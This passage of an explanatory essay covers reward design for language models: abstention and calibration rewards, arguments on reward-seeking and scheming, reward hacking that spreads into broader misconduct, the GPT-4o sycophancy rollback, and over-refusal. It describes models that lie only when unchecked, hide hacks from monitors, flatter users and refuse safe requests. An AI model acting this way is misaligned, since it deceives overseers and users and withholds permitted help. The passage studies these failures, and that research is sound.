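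Kalai and colleagues state the rule in reverse, choosing a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) for each error. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) They want test designers to state the threshold in each question's instructions. The right level of caution depends on the use, since a wrong guess in a quiz does less harm than one about a drug dose. A model can adjust its caution to each use only if it is told the penalty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, Vempala describes it as entirely theoretical, so evidence that such rewards change a model has to come from elsewhere.

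*TruthRL* (2025) tested a reward with k = 1 in GRPO and compared it with an ordinary reward that gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including abstaining. Two hypothetical groups of eight answers show the difference.

| Group | Reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 abstained, 6 wrong | Two values | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 abstained, 6 wrong | Three values | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
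| 4 right, 1 abstained, 3 wrong | Two values | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 right, 1 abstained, 3 wrong | Three values | +0.94 | −0.13 | −1.21 |

In the first group, the model learns nothing from the ordinary reward, while the three-valued one makes abstaining more likely. In the second, where the model is right more often than wrong, abstaining scores slightly below average and becomes less likely. An abstention scores above average exactly when the group's average reward is negative, meaning that there are fewer right answers than k times the number of wrong ones. This is the same threshold as before, with the model's success rate on the question in place of its confidence.

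*TruthRL* reports that under the three-valued reward, abstention rose steadily on one group of questions and fell on another, so the model had not learned to abstain everywhere. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method reduced false answers by 28.9% and raised a measure of truthfulness by 21.1% across four tests of factual knowledge.

### Too much abstaining

A model that never answers earns 0, and scoring above that can be difficult when errors are penalised. On SimpleQA, even the more cautious OpenAI model was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted. With a penalty of 1 per error, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

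During training, a penalty for wrong answers can make a weakness permanent. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 30% of the time and could reach 80% with practice. With k at 1, an attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training teaches the model to abstain. Once all eight answers in a group are abstentions, every score is 0 and learning stops. This is the hot stove effect again, since the model no longer makes the attempts that would show it had improved. A designer could train for correctness first and introduce the penalty later, when the success rate reflects what the model can do.

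The opposite problem occurs if the model hardly ever abstains to begin with. Abstentions are then too rare for training to strengthen, as are right answers to very hard problems. Showing the model a few worked examples of abstaining before reinforcement learning would help.

### Rewards for stating confidence

Abstaining also throws away information, because a user may want a guess that is 40% likely to be right as long as the model labels it as such. Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models to do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

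r = c − (q − c)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

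Some rewards for honest confidence can favour a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. A common alternative to the squared penalty deducts the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, whether the answer was right or wrong. Under that rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The squared penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1, the reward for being right.

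Damani and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR reduced this error from 0.37 to 0.03 on a question-answering task and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics, with little change in accuracy. Each user can then set a confidence threshold after training, so the designer doesn't have to choose one k for everybody.

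A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right half the time and always states a confidence of 0.5 has an error of 0, but its confidence is useless for choosing between answers. The reward does favour making this distinction. If half the questions have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%, always stating 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.25, while stating 0.9 and 0.1 respectively earns 0.41.

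## How rewarded and penalised behaviour becomes character

A model that has learned to state its confidence honestly on mathematics problems may have become more honest in general, or it may only have learned what to write after a mathematics answer. Either way, it earns the same reward in training. The two outcomes are different dispositions, and the difference shows in situations the designer never scored. Developers call a language model's lasting set of dispositions its character.

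Rewards score individual answers, so a designer who wants a model to have good character has to guess what led it to give each high-scoring answer. A model may admit a mistake because it cares about accuracy or because it has learned that graders like admissions, and training can strengthen either motive.

### Whether agents come to want reward

In a policy-gradient rule such as REINFORCE, the reward only scales the update, and the policy doesn't need to receive the reward as an input. Building on this, Alexander Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce a reward optimiser, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

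Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens habits built from those. Later, the robot may work out that the button causes the updates. It could then press the button itself, but no earlier reward has strengthened pressing it to cause updates. A robot that cares about tidying also has a reason to avoid the button, because the reward would train it to press the button instead of tidying.

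One objection is that training selects for whatever earns the most reward, and an agent that wants reward should earn the most. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't make that their main aim. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot receives a reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours wanting the reward, wanting the goal and wanting red objects. The CoinRun agent, which ran to the right instead of collecting the coin, had learned to pursue something that accompanied its reward.

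Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return, but Turner doubts that such proofs apply to real agents. He imagines a drug on the far side of the world that brings an enormous reward. An agent whose value estimates took every state into account would eventually cross the world for the drug. But a real agent that never tries the drug never learns its value, and an agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

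The evidence from people is mixed. Turner thinks people usually avoid a life of artificial pleasure because they have come to care about other things, such as dogs. But he expects that most people would choose enjoyment without pizza over pizza they didn't enjoy. He concludes that reward can become a secondary motive.

Turner noted in a later edit that the argument mainly concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly. By contrast, some agents predict the reward of several plans and choose the plan with the highest prediction. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

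Turner's robot has no thoughts about reward for an early update to strengthen, but a language model may, because it has been trained on text about reinforcement learning before that stage of its own training begins. Turner had not analysed this case in 2022. He has since withdrawn one of his arguments because of it and now considers reward-seeking more likely, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

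Varied training may also favour reward-seeking. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 starts with the thought "what would score well here?", which helps with every task, while the other attempts rely on habits that each help with a single task. If each round has one attempt at each of 100 tasks, training strengthens the general thought 0.1 times per round on average and each habit about once. With 10,000 tasks, it strengthens the thought about ten times per round and each habit still only about once. Turner had mentioned this possibility, and *Physics of RL* explores it with a mathematical toy model in which even a very rare tendency to reason about reward wins if the training is diverse enough. The model doesn't measure how rare the tendency is in real systems.

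Reward hacking in current models is weak evidence for either view. A coding model that rewrites a test may want a high score, may want the test to pass, or may do it out of habit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking, but warns that an agent might instead want something close to reward, which would bring different risks. A more direct test is to let a model edit the code that computes its reward. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with a model they had trained on a series of milder exploits, and it altered the code in fewer than 1% of trials. A model that mainly wanted reward would probably have done so more often, unless it expected someone to notice.

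### Honest, or careful not to get caught

Steven Byrnes reaches a pessimistic conclusion that doesn't depend on whether agents want reward itself. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that almost all rewards now in use would eventually produce agents that scheme, meaning that they appear cooperative while looking for chances to do serious harm undetected. He is mainly concerned with future agents that learn and plan as people do. He thinks the argument also covers language models if they come to owe most of their ability to reinforcement learning. It has five steps:

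1. Almost every reward depends only on what an observer can see from outside, such as the agent's actions or the text it writes. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist".
2. A reward of this kind can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying.
3. No checker catches every lie, and an agent can learn a rule only by sometimes breaking it. Some lies therefore go unpunished and earn a reward.
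4. "Be honest" fits most of the rewards the agent has received, but "be honest unless nobody will notice" fits all of them. Training moves the agent towards the second rule.
5. An agent that likes undetected rule-breaking in small matters will like it in large ones. For example, it might want to copy itself secretly onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and computing power for almost any purpose.

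To check the fourth step with numbers, suppose an agent does 100 tasks and can earn 1 extra point on each by lying. A checker examines 90 of the tasks and deducts 5 points for each lie it finds.

| Policy | Extra reward on 90 checked tasks | Extra reward on 10 unchecked tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always lie | −360 | 10 | −350 |
| Lie only when unchecked | 0 | 10 | 10 |

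Raising the penalty to 50 makes the constant liar's score far worse but doesn't change the selective liar's 10-point gain. Checking 99 tasks instead of 90 cuts that gain to 1 point. But if the agent can't tell which tasks the checker will examine, each lie loses 3.5 points on average and honesty scores best. The argument therefore applies only to an agent that can predict when it will get caught. Byrnes expects capable agents to manage this, since game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in *Pac-Man* except when they turn blue.

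A designer might blur the difference with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave without getting caught. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doubts that penalties for misbehaving in them would change what an agent wants. He argues that a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times would still leave if a riot killed the guards and the front door stood open, because punishment has only taught him which escapes fail. The comparison assumes part of its conclusion, though, because the prisoner wanted freedom before he was ever punished, while an agent's wants come at least partly from the same training that contains the honeypots.

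Another proposal is to improve the checker as the agent improves, for instance with AI assistants. Byrnes replied that the assistants won't be perfect, so the agent will still get away with something. One commenter objected that they only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. Byrnes granted that assistants might keep the agent from becoming much sneakier, but not that they would remove its desire to break rules when unseen. He compared the agent to a child who enjoys climbing trees and so would like to go into space. An adult can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but would have to prevent every climb to keep the child from wanting to go.

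The same commenter pointed out that training rewards an agent only for results within a limited time. Seizing power would take longer than that to produce results, so training shouldn't favour it. Byrnes answered that people make plans far beyond their experience, and that his ten-year-old son has a career plan covering 30 years. The commenter thought the argument supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". Another commenter expected companies to reward results over ever longer periods, which would weaken the protection a time limit gives.

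Byrnes accepts that training on human ratings has not yet produced models that secretly plan coups. He thinks this is because little of a model's ability comes from such training. Models trained with verifiable rewards have lied and cheated, but he doesn't count their obvious lies as examples of the failure he describes, because developers can see them and train them away.

Researchers have found that penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to conceal it. This supports the fourth step on a small scale. The fifth step has much less evidence behind it, because it predicts that an agent will extend small, undetected faults to actions unlike anything in its training. An agent might instead learn many narrow exceptions without acquiring a general liking for getting away with misconduct.

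### A reward that responds to thoughts

Byrnes bases his alternative on human social life. People sometimes keep promises and help strangers when nobody is watching, and he thinks the brain's primary rewards partly explain this. A person who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased then, although nothing outside their mind has changed. Imagining a friend's approval can feel good too. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to thoughts as well as to events.

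An AI system built on this principle would have a reward that depends partly on the activity inside its network. It could then be penalised for thinking about deceiving someone, even if the lie succeeded. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes presents this as a research programme for neuroscientists and AI researchers, since nobody yet knows what code would produce compassion or respect for rules. He also admits that he hasn't shown in detail why his own argument wouldn't apply to such a reward.

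One commenter doubted that reading an agent's thoughts would help. If a detector inside the network sometimes misses a deceptive thought, training could teach the agent to deceive in ways the detector doesn't recognise. "Be honest unless the detector will miss it" has the same form as the rule that worried Byrnes. Byrnes partly agreed, noting that curiosity rewards also depend on an agent's internal state and don't make the agent safer. Reading thoughts could still help if deceptive thoughts are harder to disguise than deceptive actions. Researchers would have to test whether they are.

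Another commenter proposed a reward function that estimates its own uncertainty and subtracts, say, five standard deviations from its reward estimate. Suppose a strange plan has an estimated reward of 8 with a standard deviation of 2, and a familiar plan has 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The adjusted rewards are −2 and 2.5, so the agent prefers the familiar plan. Byrnes had warned that penalties for unfamiliar plans would also block good new ideas. The commenter answered that the agent could run small, safe experiments until the uncertainty fell. The proposal would help in strange situations that the reward function misjudges, but it would do little about an ordinary lie that the function scores as the truth with low uncertainty.

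### From reward hacking to wider misconduct

The models in "Countdown-Code" that learned to rewrite tests also cheated on ordinary programming tasks. Researchers have also looked for changes in behaviour much further from the original exploit. Mia Taylor and colleagues built *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) from harmless tasks whose instructions reveal a flaw in the scoring. In one task, the model writes a thank-you note that is scored by counting phrases such as "grateful". Training models to exploit such flaws led to misaligned behaviour outside these tasks.

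Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to hack during reinforcement learning misbehaved in other ways too, but less so when their instructions permitted the hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found the same pattern in a separate experiment. Measures of misalignment rose at about the time a model began to hack, and did not rise in training runs where it never learned to. Models whose prompts described the hack as acceptable scored about as well as models that had never hacked.

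The effect of permission suggests that training strengthens more than the visible behaviour. Exploiting a test is cheating unless the model has been told it may do so, in which case it is following instructions. The model may write the same code and earn the same reward in both cases, but the updates strengthen different ways of reaching that code, which fits Turner's account of reward.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this permission as a belief, by training it on invented documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed the belief when questioned, defended it in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably. But misalignment still spread once it learned to hack. The model could apparently state the belief without using it while hacking, whereas a permission in the prompt was present on every attempt.

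Researchers have offered two explanations for the spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, then applies this strategy to other evaluators. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, favour an explanation based on personas, in which a model has learned to imitate many kinds of character from human text, and rewarding a bad act makes the bad characters more likely in general. If the second explanation is right, permission should help because good characters also do what they are told. If the first is right, it is less clear why permission should help, since a model with permission still has to study how the scoring works.

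Learning to hack tasks doesn't always have severe effects. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model on coding tasks that it could hack. The model learned to hack them and became slightly more likely to take harmful actions in simulated office work, but its rate of egregious misconduct stayed near zero. Differences in the base model, the instructions or the kind of hack might explain why some models change more than others.

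### When user ratings joined the reward

A reward can change a deployed model's character even if the model never cheats on tests. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and then restored the previous version.

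OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

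Such a shift can happen suddenly. Suppose a candid answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 from the primary signal and 0.9 from users.

| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If two separate changes each add 25 percentage points to the weight of user ratings, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would find no problem. OpenAI likewise reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own. It doesn't publish the weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

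OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it, but this trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later said that this was the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release.

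### Character training against an opposing reward

Developers also train character deliberately. They write a constitution, a document describing the traits and rules they want, and train the model until it follows them. Later reinforcement learning may reward the opposite behaviour, for example when a coding task accidentally gives credit for cheating. Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens in such a conflict.

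Researchers started with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and wrote constitutions with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The cheese rule is useful because the original model had no such preference, so any preference had to come from the training. They trained the model first on synthetic documents about the rules, then on answers written with the constitution in view, and finally with 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another model judged how well it followed the constitution.

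In the first conflict, the researchers rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, but continued to penalise harmful answers to the same requests in plain form. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in mathematical form, up from 8%. The character-trained models had reached 60%, and after 120 steps they had caught up.

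Rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the character-trained models still reached 65%. A model whose character training left out the rule against harm resisted about as well as the others, so the rule did not cause the delay. Reminding the models of their constitution afterwards did not restore their earlier refusals.

The original model still hardly ever answered harmful requests that were stated plainly or wrapped in a story. It had learned to refuse harmful requests unless they looked like mathematics. A model can evidently learn a rule with an exception when training penalises one case and rewards the other, as Byrnes's fourth step requires. The exception here depended on the request's style, which is easier to recognise than whether anybody is checking.

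By the end, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers followed reasoning that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One wrote that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". The original model often gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary calculation. Character training had taught the models to consult their rules, but the new training rewarded only the final answer, so a model that consulted its rules and then found a way round them would have earned the reward. A developer who reads the reasoning could at least notice this kind of excuse.

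For the second conflict, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested them on other coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on one set rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Mixing in questions about the constitution, at about a quarter of each training step, did not help. These were single questions rather than long coding tasks, so the models may have learned to discuss cheating properly without applying the rule to code.

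On another set of coding tasks, AI monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. The character-trained models seemed to hack on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. In related work cited by Khursheed and colleagues, Colognese and Ward (2026) found that when models that had learned an anti-cheating character later learned to hack, they made more excuses and more often left the hack out of their written reasoning.

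Some of the character survived in behaviour that the new reward did not target. After learning to cheat at coding, the character-trained models still exploited the tasks in "School of Reward Hacks" about half as often as the original model. Learning to answer harmful requests made the original model lie more on an honesty test but barely changed the character-trained models' results. The taste in cheese mostly survived both kinds of training, while the preference for America often faded.

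The researchers also compared three versions of the constitution, in which the rules were given no justification, justified by the constitution's authority or justified by American interests. The choice of version made little difference. Other researchers had found that explaining the values behind rules helps models apply them to new cases, so these justifications may have been too artificial to help, or an opposing reward may overpower any explanation. The researchers ran character training only once for each version, on one small model, and every coding task in the second conflict allowed cheating. Few developers would reward harmful answers so directly, so the experiment is better evidence of what an opposing reward can do than of what happens in ordinary training.

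### Rewarding good traits and penalising bad ones

A good act might shape a model's wider character, just as a bad one can. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with conversations designed around 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, across 12 fields, including medicine, law and education. They trained one model with 5% of its reinforcement learning on these conversations and 95% on standard data. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computing on standard data alone.

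The trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model also resisted harmful prompts better and kept more of its good behaviour after the researchers trained it to give bad medical advice.

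A narrower version of the experiment is better evidence that traits spread. The researchers limited the special 5% to conversations about health, then tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for general misalignment rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be due to chance.

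The researchers attribute these results to broad traits that influence behaviour in many situations. They also compared scores across a range of OpenAI models and found that a single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation between alignment evaluations, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. Most of the variation is specific to particular evaluations, so a model's score on one alignment test is only weak evidence of its overall character.

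The results don't show whether it is better to reward good traits or to penalise bad ones, because the scoring did both. Each conversation came with a description of what a good answer should do and which faults it should avoid. Using only positive or only negative numbers would not have separated the two either, because withholding a point has the same effect as deducting one in group scoring. The practical choice is what to score for, and scoring only for faults would give an empty answer a perfect score.

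Suppose someone asks how to safely stop taking a medicine. The model can refuse, give a careful answer or give a reckless one. The scorer deducts 1 point for harmful content, but it also wrongly deducts the point from 10% of careful answers.

| Scoring rule | Refusal | Careful answer | Reckless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for harm | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Penalty for harm, plus 1 point for answering the question | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

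With only the penalty, the best policy is to refuse, just as it can be best for a model to abstain when it loses points for wrong answers. If useful answers also earn credit, the best policy is to answer carefully, even though the scorer still makes the same mistakes.

Real models have become too quick to refuse. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an earlier assistant often avoided controversial questions because human raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. After one objectionable question, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation, so its evasiveness had spread beyond the requests for which it was rewarded. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models on 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and found that Llama 2 refused many of them.

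Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing situations in which a blanket refusal would be a poor answer. They conclude from the detailed scores and from reading sample answers that their model showed better judgement rather than just more hedging or refusal.

None of these experiments directly compares rewarding good traits with penalising bad ones. Zhu and colleagues made that comparison for mathematics, but they measured ability rather than character. To test character, researchers could train copies of one model on the same conversations, rewarding some only for good conduct and penalising others only for faults. They would have to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers, because otherwise a model that refused everything would appear to have the best character.
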